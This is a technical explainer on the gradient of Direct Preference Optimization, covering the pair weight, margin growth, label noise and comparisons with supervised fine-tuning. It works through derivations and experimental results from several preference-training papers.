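The weight reaches 0.1 when the margin is log 9, or about 2.2. That is a gap of 22 nats at β = 0.1 and 4.4 nats at β = 0.5. A gap of 22 nats multiplies the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one by 3.6 billion, but if both responses have 200 tokens, it takes a change of only 0.055 nats per token, or about 5.5% in each token's probability. Two responses of 20 tokens would need ten times that change per token. For the same change per token, the weight therefore falls earlier for long responses.

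*Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) applies DPO to models that match images with text. It also argues that DPO keeps the model from straying too far from its starting point by giving less emphasis to inputs that are already good enough. The weight falls as m rises, though one clause in the paper reverses the sign and says it falls as −m rises. This weighting does slow the policy's departure from the reference, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move, because the weight never reaches zero.

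### Which way β acts

β can be correctly described as a temperature or an inverse temperature, depending on the formula. Rafailov and colleagues call it a temperature in a comment in their code, while Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026) call it an inverse temperature in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*. In the optimal policy, π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, a larger β reduces the effect of a given reward, as a temperature would. In the modelled choice probability, σ(βg), from which the pair weight is derived, a larger β increases the effect of a given gap.

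Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first push five times as large, but it also makes the weight fall sooner. At a gap of about 5 nats, the push is 0.038 for both values. The larger β gives a stronger push below that gap and a weaker one above it. *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the same pattern for SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over tokens. There too, a larger β strengthens the updates on pairs with a negative gap and makes those on pairs with a positive gap fade faster.

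Adaptive optimisers such as RMSprop and Adam cancel most of the fivefold difference in initial gradient size between β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, but the ratios between pairs in a batch remain. A pair with a gap of −5 gets 2.3 times the weight of one with a gap of 10 if β is 0.1, and 138 times the weight if β is 0.5. With these optimisers, a larger β mainly makes the weight of learned pairs fall earlier and closer to zero. This fits the original meaning of β as the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

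Dividing by the recent size of the gradient also makes falling pair weights less effective at slowing training. If the weights of all pairs fall together, the running average of the gradient's size falls too, with some delay, and the steps regain much of their former size. The weights then mainly determine which pairs most influence the direction of the update, while the learning-rate schedule has more effect on how far the policy moves.

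### How fast a margin grows

For a single pair under plain gradient descent, one can solve for the whole course of the margin. Suppose the policy chooses between only two responses and has one adjustable score for each, s_w and s_l, so that

π_θ(y_w|x) = e^(s_w) / ( e^(s_w) + e^(s_l) )

The difference between the two log-probabilities is then simply s_w − s_l. A step with learning rate η raises s_w by ηβσ(−m) and lowers s_l by the same amount, so the gap g grows by 2ηβσ(−m). If the steps are small enough to treat as continuous, and the unit of time t absorbs the factor 2η, this becomes

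dg/dt = β σ(−m)

Multiplying by β and writing out σ(−m) gives an equation for the margin alone:

dm/dt = β² / (1 + e^m)

Moving everything that contains m to the left gives (1 + e^m) dm = β² dt. Integrating from m = 0 at t = 0 gives

e^m + m − 1 = β²t

Xu and colleagues derive this law for an arbitrary starting margin. For a pair that starts at zero, it gives the following times.

| Pair weight | Margin m | Rescaled time β²t |
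|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.27 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 103 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 1,005 |

Once the margin m is large, e^m is much larger than the other terms on the left, so m is close to log(β²t). The margin therefore never stops growing, but it grows more and more slowly. Training ten times as long adds 2.3 to the margin, which at β = 0.1 adds 23 nats to the gap.

During training, m rises much faster for mis-ordered pairs than for correctly ordered ones. A pair at m = −4 takes 5 units of rescaled time to reach zero, because its weight stays between 0.98 and 0.5. Rising from zero to +4 takes about 58 units.

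The law also implies that, under plain gradient descent, a short run with a small β can finish closer to the reference than the same run with a large β, even though a small β is supposed to penalize departures less. In unscaled time t, a pair's weight falls to 0.1 at t = 41 if β is 0.5 and at t = 1,020 if β is 0.1. The larger β produces the larger gap until about t = 190, when both gaps are about 7.6 nats. After that, the gap at β = 0.1 is larger.

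### Measured margins

Xu and colleagues tested the growth law on real language models. In their main runs, they trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. They used AdamW, a version of Adam, with an effective batch size of four pairs. They took the data from 500 problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, each with one solution verified as correct and one as incorrect. For comparison, they also trained with IPO, a loss whose weight reaches zero at a chosen gap, here 5 nats. Their "margin" is a difference in log-probabilities, so it corresponds to g rather than m.

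After 2,000 steps, DPO's gap had reached 1,540 nats, while IPO's fluctuated around 5. On six more models from five families, DPO's gap ended between 204 and 629 nats and IPO's between 0.5 and 7.2. Across models, DPO's gap appears to keep growing and IPO's to level off.

The evidence that DPO's gap grows logarithmically is much weaker. Xu and colleagues fitted the formula to the main run, and the curve accounts for 85% of the variance in the measured gap (R² = 0.85). But at β = 0.1, a gap of 1,540 nats is a margin of 154, and the law for an isolated pair reaches that margin only when β²t is about e^154, or 10^67. The pair's weight would then be about 10^−67. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the pair's own gradient would be exactly zero well before the margin reached 154.

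The law also gives too small a gap in a smaller experiment with two responses per prompt. The measured gap was 11 nats at step 50 and 156 at step 300, but the law, matched to the gap at step 50, gives only about 30 nats at step 300. When Xu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with four random seeds, the gaps at step 1,000 ranged from 152 to 2,219 nats. Differences in training speed could hardly explain this range, since under the law even a tenfold difference in speed changes a large gap by only 23 nats.

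AdamW is likely part of the explanation. Xu and colleagues treat it as a change in how fast time passes, so DPO's margin still grows without bound but at a different rate per step. They explicitly make no claim about that rate, which can change greatly. If there were only one pair, Adam would divide its shrinking gradient by the gradient's own recent size, so the step would barely shrink and the margin would grow almost in proportion to the number of steps. The other likely cause is that real pairs share parameters, so training on other pairs can still change a pair's margin after its own gradient has vanished.

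Xu and colleagues also trained with 4, 8 and 16 responses per prompt and compared a logarithmic curve with a straight line. The logarithmic curve fitted better with 4 and 16 responses, and the straight line fitted better with 8. Xu and colleagues, who had only six measurements per run, call the result consistent with logarithmic growth but not conclusive. A large margin also does not imply a good model. On problems from AIME, a harder mathematics competition, the correlation between margin and accuracy was only about 0.13.

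### Flipped labels

Wrong labels can stop the growth. Suppose a fraction ε of the records for a pair have the two responses the wrong way round, and let m be the margin in favour of the truly better response. Correct records push m up with weight σ(−m), and flipped records push it down with weight σ(m). The average push is proportional to

(1 − ε) σ(−m) − ε σ(m) = σ(−m) − ε

since σ(m) = 1 − σ(−m). Label noise thus subtracts a constant ε from the weight. The push is positive while the weight exceeds ε and negative once the weight falls below it, so the margin settles where σ(−m) = ε, which is

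m = log( (1 − ε) / ε )

With 10% of labels flipped, the margin settles at 2.2, or 22 nats at β = 0.1. With 20% flipped, it settles at 1.4, or 14 nats. The modelled probability of the better response then equals the share of correct labels, 1 − ε. The margin settles for the same reason as it did with the 622 people who preferred B and the 378 who preferred A, except that the disagreement now comes from labelling errors.

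The averaging assumes that correct and flipped labels act on the same margin. This holds when hundreds of people judge the same pair. But most datasets have one label per pair, so no correct label directly opposes a wrong one, and a model with enough capacity to treat each pair separately can memorise the labels. It then raises the margin of every pair in the recorded direction, including the flipped ones, and each margin follows the noise-free law, with no resting point. Correct labels on other pairs can counteract a flipped label only to the extent that the model generalises from one pair to another. The resting point is therefore least reliable when a model is trained for a long time on a small dataset.

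In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, DPO's final gap fell from 1,041 nats with clean labels to 114 with 5% of labels flipped, 97 with 10% and 64 with 20%. Memorisation cannot explain this drop. If the model had learned every recorded label equally well, the average gap measured against the true labels would have been 1 − 2ε times the clean value, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped, or about 937 nats at 5% noise. Updates from the correct and flipped labels must have opposed each other through the shared parameters.

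The gaps are still about four times larger than the formula predicts. To correct for this, Xu and colleagues replace β with a fitted constant, β_eff = β/4.4, which they say they estimated once from the clean run. The predictions are then 130, 97 and 61 nats, close to the measured values. Fitting three noise levels with one constant is decent support for the shape of the formula. But the constant changes to β/1.9 on the full dataset, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet predict it in advance.

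Their explanation of the trend, that β_eff/β rises with the amount of data, also conflicts with one of their own results. When they trained on 60,000 pairs with a loss that builds in a resting point of the same form, the measured margins were roughly 20 to 35 times the prediction, which implies a much smaller β_eff/β. They describe this as consistent with the trend, though it goes the opposite way. The comparison is imperfect because that loss has no reference policy and averages log-probabilities over tokens.

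### How a few pairs come to dominate

A real model trains on many pairs that share parameters. Let v_i be the bracket for pair i, the gradient of its log-ratio gap. With N pairs and plain gradient descent, the gap of pair j changes at the rate

dg_j/dt = (β/N) Σ_i σ(−m_i) (v_i · v_j)

The term with i = j is pair j's own contribution, which is never negative. The other pairs help pair j when their brackets point in a similar direction to its own, and hurt it when they point the opposite way. As training separates the easy pairs, their weights shrink and the sum depends mostly on the pairs that are still hard.

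If 56 pairs in a batch of 64 have a weight of 0.01 and the other 8 still have a weight of 0.5, those 8 hard pairs supply 4.0 of the total weight of 4.56, or 88%. At the start of training, when all weights were equal, their share was 12.5%. The effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, has fallen from 64 to about 10, so the batch's gradient is noisier. An adaptive optimiser then scales this smaller gradient back up, so in late training a few hard pairs may move the model almost as far per step as the whole batch did at the beginning. Whether that is desirable depends on why those pairs are hard, and some may be mislabelled.

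An easy pair has a small weight, so if hard pairs push its margin down, its own gradient does little to counter them until the margin has fallen far enough for the weight to recover. At β = 0.1, a pair with a gap of 46 nats has a weight of 0.01, and the gap must shrink by 24 nats before the weight returns to 0.1. Xu and colleagues call such falls margin collapse and argue that the recovering weight eventually stops them.

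To test this, they multiplied the rejected response's log-ratio in the loss by a factor γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the loss is ordinary DPO, and at γ = 0 it ignores the rejected response. In their theory, a higher γ makes the gradient concentrate faster. They trained on 11,600 MATH examples, tracked 50 of them, and counted a collapse when an example's margin rose above 100 nats and then fell back below it. They found 1 collapse at γ = 0, 47 at γ = 0.25, 9 at γ = 0.5, between 42 and 45 for γ from 0.7 to 0.8, and 4 at γ = 1.

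These counts don't rise steadily with γ, and ordinary DPO had almost no collapses. The threshold is also strange. For ordinary DPO at β = 0.1, a pair with a gap of 100 nats has a weight of about 0.00005, so a pair that drops from 110 to 90 nats counts as a collapse even though the policy still separates its two responses by a wide margin. However, ordinary DPO's accuracy on the tracked examples did vary a lot across seeds, from 82% to 98%. Xu and colleagues concede that their mechanism does not fully explain the pattern. The formula directly implies that the gradient concentrates on hard pairs, but these tests are weak evidence that this concentration causes collapse.

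Another experiment by Xu and colleagues suggests that the weights can shrink too soon. While training an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on its own solutions to mathematics problems, they replaced the reference with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. Each replacement reset every margin to zero and every weight to 1/2.

| Reference policy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen throughout | 50% |
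| Renewed every 2,000 steps | 68% |
| Renewed every 1,000 steps | 71% |
| Renewed every 500 steps | 71% |
| Renewed every 200 steps | 73% |

Accuracy in their preference tests is the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gives the correct solution the higher log-probability. With a frozen reference, a pair can have a large margin and a tiny weight while the policy still ranks it wrongly, as pair C did in the earlier example. Renewing the reference raises the weight of such pairs again, which may be why it helped so much here. But it also no longer ties the policy to the original model, so the policy can drift further. The figures include no spread across seeds, and each is from the best checkpoint of its run.

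All of these results come from LoRA training with AdamW. Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the reduction to two competing responses and the need to fit β_eff separately for each experiment. They also warn that the margin can grow while probability moves to responses outside the pair, which makes the margin a poor indicator of what the model will write.

### The original evidence for the weight

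Rafailov and colleagues argued that the weight was essential because a naive version of the method without it could make the language model degenerate. Their evidence came from a baseline they called Unlikelihood, which maximises the log-probability of the preferred response and minimises that of the rejected one. The second term can be scaled by an optional coefficient α between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the gradient is the bracket alone, so every pair has the same weight throughout training.

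They ran this baseline on their simplest task, writing positive film reviews, with four values of α from 0.05 to 1. They left it out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were mostly meaningless, which they attributed to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. The appendix shows its output for two summarisation prompts, and both consist largely of repeated words.

That explanation is plausible because the log-probability of the rejected response can fall indefinitely, so the baseline's loss has no lower limit. In the two-response model, the margin grows as β²t/2 when the weight is held at 1/2. When DPO's margin reaches 4.6, the unweighted margin is about 51, which at β = 0.1 is a gap of more than 500 nats.

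Two samples from one task show that an unweighted method can fail badly, but they do not isolate what the weight contributes. The reference policy enters DPO's gradient only through the weight, so removing the weight also removes the reference. The baseline lacks the reference, the extra emphasis on mis-ordered pairs, and the brake that shrinks updates on pairs the model already orders correctly. Any of these absences could have caused the repeated words. The missing brake is the most likely cause, because the emphasis on mis-ordered pairs can at most double their initial weight. Rafailov and colleagues' explanation also points to the brake.

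A controlled test would have to separate the weight's two roles: slowing training as the margins grow, and giving mis-ordered pairs priority over learned ones. One way would be to give every pair in a batch the batch's average weight, which would keep the slowdown but remove the priority. If the resulting model were just as good, the weight's benefit would come from the slowdown.

*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) compares weights more carefully, but these are second weights, added to each pair to reduce the influence of unreliable labels. It compares a fixed logistic function with one learned during training. On a summarisation task with 20% label noise, the learned weight raised the win rate from 55.0% to 61.6%. At 30% noise, the fixed weight was marginally ahead, with 61.5% against 61.1%. The choice of weight can evidently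 matter when labels are noisy, but this experiment varies the added weight, so it does not show how much DPO's own σ(−m) contributes.

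## How the update differs from supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses

The simplest way to use preference data is to throw away the rejected responses and run SFT on the preferred ones. For one pair, the gradients of the two losses are

SFT: −∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x)

DPO: −βσ(−m) ∇_θ log π_θ(y_w|x) + βσ(−m) ∇_θ log π_θ(y_l|x)

The DPO gradient is the SFT gradient for the preferred response minus the SFT gradient for the rejected one, with both multiplied by βσ(−m), where m is the margin. SFT gives every preferred response a weight of 1 throughout training, whereas DPO at β = 0.1 gives every pair a weight of 0.05 at the start and lowers it as the pair's margin grows. An adaptive optimiser cancels most of the constant factor of 20, so the lasting differences are the term for the rejected response and the weight that varies from pair to pair.

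### Pushes on individual tokens

A constant weight of 1 might suggest that SFT ignores mistakes and takes the same step whether or not the model already gets a response right. That is false, because the correction happens inside the gradient of the log-probability. At each position the network computes a score, or logit, z_k for every token k in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j). If c is the target token, then log p_c = z_c − log Σ_j e^(z_j), and its derivatives are

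1 − p_c with respect to z_c, and −p_k with respect to any other z_k

An SFT step raises the target token's logit in proportion to 1 − p_c, where p_c is the target's current probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The factor 1 − p_c is 0.02 for a target with probability 0.98 and 0.95 for one with probability 0.05. This is the same residual as in logistic regression, applied to each token instead of each pair. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) calls it the prediction gap and uses it to analyze SFT and DPO in one framework. In that framework, the effect of one training example on the model's prediction on another input depends on the prediction gap, the softmax, and how similar the two inputs are to the network.

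DPO acts differently where the two responses diverge. Both have the same context up to that point, so the −p_k terms are identical and cancel in the subtraction. The subtraction leaves +1 for the preferred token, −1 for the rejected token and 0 for every other token. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" a model chooses among four cities with the probabilities below. The DPO columns leave out the common factor βσ(−m).

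| Token | Probability | SFT push | DPO push, "Sydney" rejected | DPO push, "Perth" rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.30 | +0.70 | +1 | +1 |
| Sydney | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1 | 0 |
| Melbourne | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Perth | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0 | −1 |

SFT lowers the logit of Sydney, the model's most likely mistake, more than that of any other token, even though the training data never mentions Sydney. DPO lowers the logit of the token in the rejected response. If that token is Perth, Sydney's logit doesn't change, and Sydney becomes less likely only because Canberra's logit rises.

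A probability can rise even when its logit falls. If the four logits could move independently, the SFT step would take probability from Sydney and give nearly all of it to Canberra. Melbourne and Perth would also gain a little, because their logits fall much more slowly than Sydney's.

Apart from the common factor, each later token gets an ordinary SFT update, with its sign reversed in the rejected response. The reversed update is also proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so it is strongest on tokens that were already improbable, which can itself cause damage.

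The two methods also measure error differently. If the reference model already gave the preferred response, Canberra, a probability of 0.99, SFT would have almost nothing left to correct. DPO would still give the pair a starting weight of 1/2, as it does every pair, because its weight depends only on how the model has changed from the reference.

### When the two updates coincide

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, β is 1, and the reference gives each response a probability of one half. The reference terms cancel, and since π_θ(y_l|x) = 1 − π_θ(y_w|x), the margin is

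m = log( π_θ(y_w|x) / (1 − π_θ(y_w|x)) )

The logistic function inverts this transformation, so σ(m) = π_θ(y_w|x). The DPO loss, −log σ(m), is therefore −log π_θ(y_w|x), which is the SFT loss. Since the two losses are the same function of θ, their gradients and updates are identical for any network. The pair weight, σ(−m) = 1 − π_θ(y_w|x), is in this case the softmax residual in the SFT gradient.

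Real prompts have more than two responses. Keep β = 1 and a reference that gives y_w and y_l equal probability, and write π_w and π_l for the policy's probabilities. The DPO loss is then −log( π_w / (π_w + π_l) ), and the SFT loss splits into two parts:

−log π_w = −log( π_w / (π_w + π_l) ) − log( π_w + π_l )

SFT thus does what DPO does and also moves probability onto the pair from all other responses. DPO has no term for this second effect, so its loss could not distinguish the two policies in the earlier three-response example, one of which wrote the unrated answer C half the time. If B is the preferred response, the SFT loss is 0.50 for the better policy and 1.19 for the other.

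### How fast a bad response disappears

The earlier model of margin growth, with two responses and one adjustable score for each, also shows how quickly each method removes a rejected response. Let p be the policy's probability of y_l. An SFT step with learning rate η raises the preferred score by ηp and lowers the rejected one by ηp, whereas a DPO step changes each by ηβσ(−m). Since p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of change of the difference between the scores,

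SFT: dp/dt = −2η p² (1 − p)

DPO: dp/dt = −2ηβ σ(−m) p (1 − p)

Xu and colleagues derive the rates at which a bad response loses probability under SFT and DPO. They use these rates to distinguish methods that directly push down a named response from methods such as SFT, which lower its probability only because the total must stay at one. If p is the bad response's probability, the rate is proportional to p² under SFT and to p under DPO, as long as the pair weight σ(−m) does not shrink much. SFT is therefore faster when p is above βσ(−m), which is 0.05 at β = 0.1 and a pair weight of 1/2, and DPO is faster when p is below it.

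Training starts from a reference model that gives each response a probability of one half. The table shows how long the rejected response's probability takes to fall from there, in units that absorb the factor 2η.

| Probability of y_l | Time under SFT | Time under DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 47 |
| 0.01 | 103 | 104 |
| 0.001 | 1,005 | 169 |
| 0.000001 | about 1,000,000 | 436 |

DPO's rate falls slightly faster than linearly as p shrinks, because its weight shrinks too. For small p the weight is roughly p^β, so the rate is close to p^1.1 at β = 0.1. At β = 1 the rate becomes p², as the identity between the two updates requires.

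The crossing at 0.05 is unlikely to appear in a real training run, because it assumes plain gradient descent with the same learning rate for both methods. In practice, trainers use adaptive optimisers and usually a much lower rate for DPO. The difference in the powers of p does not depend on the learning rate. The comparison also suits single tokens better than whole responses. In the table of cities, SFT's push on Sydney's logit is 0.60 and DPO's is 0.05, while on Perth's logit SFT's push is 0.02 and DPO's is again 0.05. A 200-token response has such a small probability that SFT applies almost no push to it as a string, and can affect it only through what it shares with other text.

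### A direction instead of a target

Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, used training on the preferred responses alone as a baseline. In their dialogue experiment, they fine-tuned a model of 2.8 billion parameters on those responses and then trained it further with DPO. GPT-4 judged the DPO model's answers better than the dataset's own preferred responses more often than not, which was not true of the fine-tuned model's answers. Both stages used the same preferred responses, so the gain came either from the contrast with the rejected ones or from the extra training.

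More recent experiments show the difference more clearly by using preferred responses that are worse than what the model already writes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that DPO can improve a model on such data as long as the preferred response is better than the rejected one. Their cleanest test measures a trivial property, the number of bold section headings in an answer, which averaged 5.9 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before training.

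| Training | Headings after training |
|---|---|
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings in both | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards the number of headings in the training responses, although it did not match that number exactly, and training on responses with nine headings produced 24.6. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the preferred and rejected responses, and went far past anything in the data, until nearly every word was a heading. Only DPO turned a preference for three headings over two into 81 headings.

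A formula in Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, explains the overshoot. If preferred responses come from a distribution π_w(y|x) and rejected ones independently from π_l(y|x), the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · ( π_w(y|x) / π_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the source of preferred responses 30% and the source of rejected responses 20%. SFT trained to its optimum would lower the model to 30%. DPO's optimum multiplies the model's odds of a correct answer by the ratio of the preferred source's odds to the rejected source's, raised to the power 1/β. That ratio is 1.71 here, so at β = 1 the model rises from 40% to 53%. At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.71^10, or about 220, and the model rises above 99%. This example unrealistically assumes that the responses differ only in correctness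 and that training reaches the optimum. It still shows that a weak source of preferred responses need not limit the result.

Geng and colleagues found the same pattern on ordinary benchmarks, though with smaller effects. They kept only the responses in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, that came from models clearly weaker than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training, 56.1 after SFT on the preferred responses and 64.5 after DPO on the pairs. In another experiment, they used the model's own answers as the preferred responses and answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the rejected ones. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3, SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The DPO gains of about half a point are small, but DPO training alone is unlikely to have produced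 them, since reversing the labels lowered the average.

Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly developed model that had been through SFT but not preference training, gained the most. Geng and colleagues paired answers from Qwen 2.5 3B with answers from the 1.5B version and always labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. DPO on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. The original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on models of up to 72 billion parameters and on GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0. The 3B model scored 57.5, about the same as Tülu-3-8B-SFT before DPO.

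To explain the result, Geng and colleagues prove a theorem about logistic regression, in which a student, two teachers and the correct classifier are all vectors, and accuracy depends on the angle to the correct one. Let α_0, α_c and α_r be the cosines of that angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The useful part of the update is

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²)

This is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if the student is better than both. A noise term can offset it, and measures how far the difference between the teachers happens to reinforce the student's own errors. In many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the noise term is small for most pairs of teachers. Language models that learned from similar text may well share errors, which would make the noise larger than the theorem suggests. The proof also uses the plain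 difference of log-probabilities as its loss, with a constant weight on every pair, so it supports the bracket in the DPO gradient but does not cover the weight σ(−m).

### The test in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes the same comparison on long reasoning traces. The preferred responses came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B.

| Model | Average over ten benchmarks |
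|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B, source of preferred responses | 83.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, source of rejected responses | 35.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B after SFT | 70.3 |
| The same, with further SFT on the preferred responses | 64.5 |
| The same, with DPO on the pairs | 72.9 |

Further SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised the scores in mathematics and coding, such as the one on the 2025 AIME competition problems (58.8 to 66.3), but lowered the score on a test of instruction following from 79.7 to 75.2.

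The source of the preferred responses scored 13 points higher than the model in training, although people often cite this result as a case of weak data helping. The developers conjecture that the responses were weak relative to the data the model had already seen in SFT. That may be right, but it is hard to tell from one comparison, because a model that has just finished a long SFT stage can also get worse if the new text differs in style or the learning rate is too high.

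*Olmo 3* shows that the same preferred responses can hurt a model under supervised fine-tuning and help it under DPO. But DPO does not always help. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) found that DPO on the 7B version of this preference data at first produced a model less accurate than the SFT checkpoint. Instella-MoE is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, and mechanisms meant to spread the load between experts were disrupting the routing. With these on, the top-ranked expert changed for 54% of tokens relative to the SFT model. Switching them off reduced this to 5%, and DPO then improved response quality without harming reasoning.

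### The case for better preferred responses

Pan and colleagues reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the quality of the preferred responses largely determines how well DPO works. They started from the same Tülu-3-8B-SFT model as Geng and colleagues, collected five responses to each prompt, and ranked them with a reward model. The scores below are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback prompts. The model scored 12.7 before this training.

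| Pairs | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| Best preferred to worst | 36.5 |
| Best preferred to second best | 33.6 |
| Second best preferred to worst | 30.9 |
| Second worst preferred to worst | 25.8 |

Using the second-best response instead of the worst as the rejected one lowered performance by about 3 points, while using the second-worst instead of the best as the preferred one lowered it by almost 11. Because a worse preferred response also narrows the gap between the two, Pan and colleagues ran a further test in which they varied either the quality of the preferred response or the gap while holding the other roughly constant. Raising the reward score of the preferred responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points, and widening the gap with identical preferred responses added 0.8 to 1.4. Per unit of reward score, that is 2.3 to 4.0 points for quality and 0.3 to 0.9 for the gap.

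They also prove that DPO is nearly the same as SFT when the preferred responses are fixed and the rejected ones are fresh samples from the current policy. The average of ∇_θ log π_θ(y|x) over samples from π_θ is Σ_y ∇_θ π_θ(y|x), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. If every pair had a weight of 1/2, the rejected responses would contribute nothing on average, and the update would be β/2 times the SFT update. But for a small margin m, the weight is about 1/2 − m/4. The −m/4 term pushes a sampled response down more strongly if the policy has made it more probable than it was under the reference. On average this adds the gradient of a KL penalty, (β²/4) KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref), so in this setting the variation in the pair weight holds the policy near the reference.

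Pan and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing this form of DPO with continued SFT on the best responses. With UltraFeedback, SFT scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 37.6. With a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the scores were 18.7 and 19.0. SFT on the preferred responses clearly helped here, but it did harm in the experiments of Geng and colleagues and in *Olmo 3*.

### What would reconcile the results

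Part of the disagreement may come from the range of data. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap between preferred and rejected responses until the gap reached about 0.55, and then levelled off. Preferred responses from the 1.5B model, which is much weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, gave a smaller gain, but improving the preferred responses beyond the level of the model in training added little. If even the narrow gaps in Pan and colleagues' data were past the point where performance levelled off, widening them would not have helped much. This is only a guess, because the two groups measured quality on different scales.

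The choice of benchmark probably matters as well. A reward model that ranks responses is likely to share some preferences with the language model that judges AlpacaEval 2. In the same experiments by Pan and colleagues, using the best response as the preferred one, instead of the second worst, added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 1.1 on grade-school mathematics and 0.9 on instruction following. Geng and colleagues averaged over eleven benchmarks, most of which test knowledge, reasoning or coding.

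A model trained with DPO can write much better responses than the preferred ones in its training data, although Pan and colleagues consider this unreasonable to expect. In the experiment with Qwen 2.5 3B, the source of the preferred responses scored 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and training on them raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score from 12.2 to 36.1. Pan and colleagues' own formula allows this, since the exponent 1/β is 10 at β = 0.1. They illustrate the limit they propose with β = 1 and rejected responses from the reference model, the case in which the optimum is exactly π_w.

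The same exponent amplifies every other difference between the two sources. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, examine this problem. If a formatting habit appears in a fraction p_c of the preferred responses and p_r of the rejected ones, and the two occur independently, then guessing the label from that habit alone succeeds with probability

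1/2 + |p_c − p_r| / 2

If one source shows the habit in 80% of its responses and the other in 20%, the guess is right 80% of the time. The odds of the habit then differ by a factor of 16 between the sources, so at β = 0.1 DPO's optimum amplifies the habit far more than it amplifies the difference in correctness in the earlier example. When all pairs come from the same two models, adding more pairs does not remove the problem. On grade-school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting could separate one pair of models with an area under the ROC curve of 100%, and another pair with 83%.

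Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from OLMo 2's preference data but replaced the response pairs, which had been built using many models and a judge, with pairs from one larger and one smaller model. On a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the original data raised the average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while the two-model data, averaged over several choices of the two models, lowered it by 0.1. The models trained on the two-model data still ordered about 27% more of their training pairs correctly by implicit reward. A likely explanation is that once formatting has given a pair a large margin, the pair has little weight in the gradient, so the model learns little about what made the better response better.

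These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, who improved a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model from 50.0 to 55.0 using a single pair of Qwen models, compared with 54.8 using the original data. The two studies differ in model size, generators, benchmarks and loss, as Curci and colleagues divide log-probabilities by length. Curci and colleagues also did not manipulate formatting directly. They instead drew responses from nine models without a judge. This gave better results than single pairs for three of four trained models, but much worse results than the judged data. These findings support their explanation but do not prove it.

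The content of rejected responses can matter even when the preferred ones stay the same. In programming experiments by Cai and colleagues, using random gibberish of matched length as the rejected responses gave little improvement over continued training on the preferred responses alone. Wrong programs written for other prompts worked better than gibberish, even with their tokens shuffled. Gibberish added little even though it would probably receive the lowest possible reward score, and so have the widest possible gap from the preferred response. An informative rejected response seems to broadly resemble an answer to the task while differing from the preferred response in a way that matters.

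An experiment to settle the question would have to vary the sources of the preferred and rejected responses independently, with length and formatting matched, on the same starting models and benchmarks. Each combination of sources would also need an SFT run on the preferred responses, with a learning rate tuned for SFT.

### Choosing between them, and the usual order

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) treats SFT as a special case of the same kind of implicit-reward learning as DPO. In this derivation, SFT corresponds to measuring the distance between distributions by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and it lacks the KL term that would keep the policy close to a reference. Without that term, only the size and number of the steps keep the policy near its starting point, so tuning matters. This fits the paper's finding that lower learning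 rates improve SFT considerably, and it means some comparisons may exaggerate the harm SFT does.

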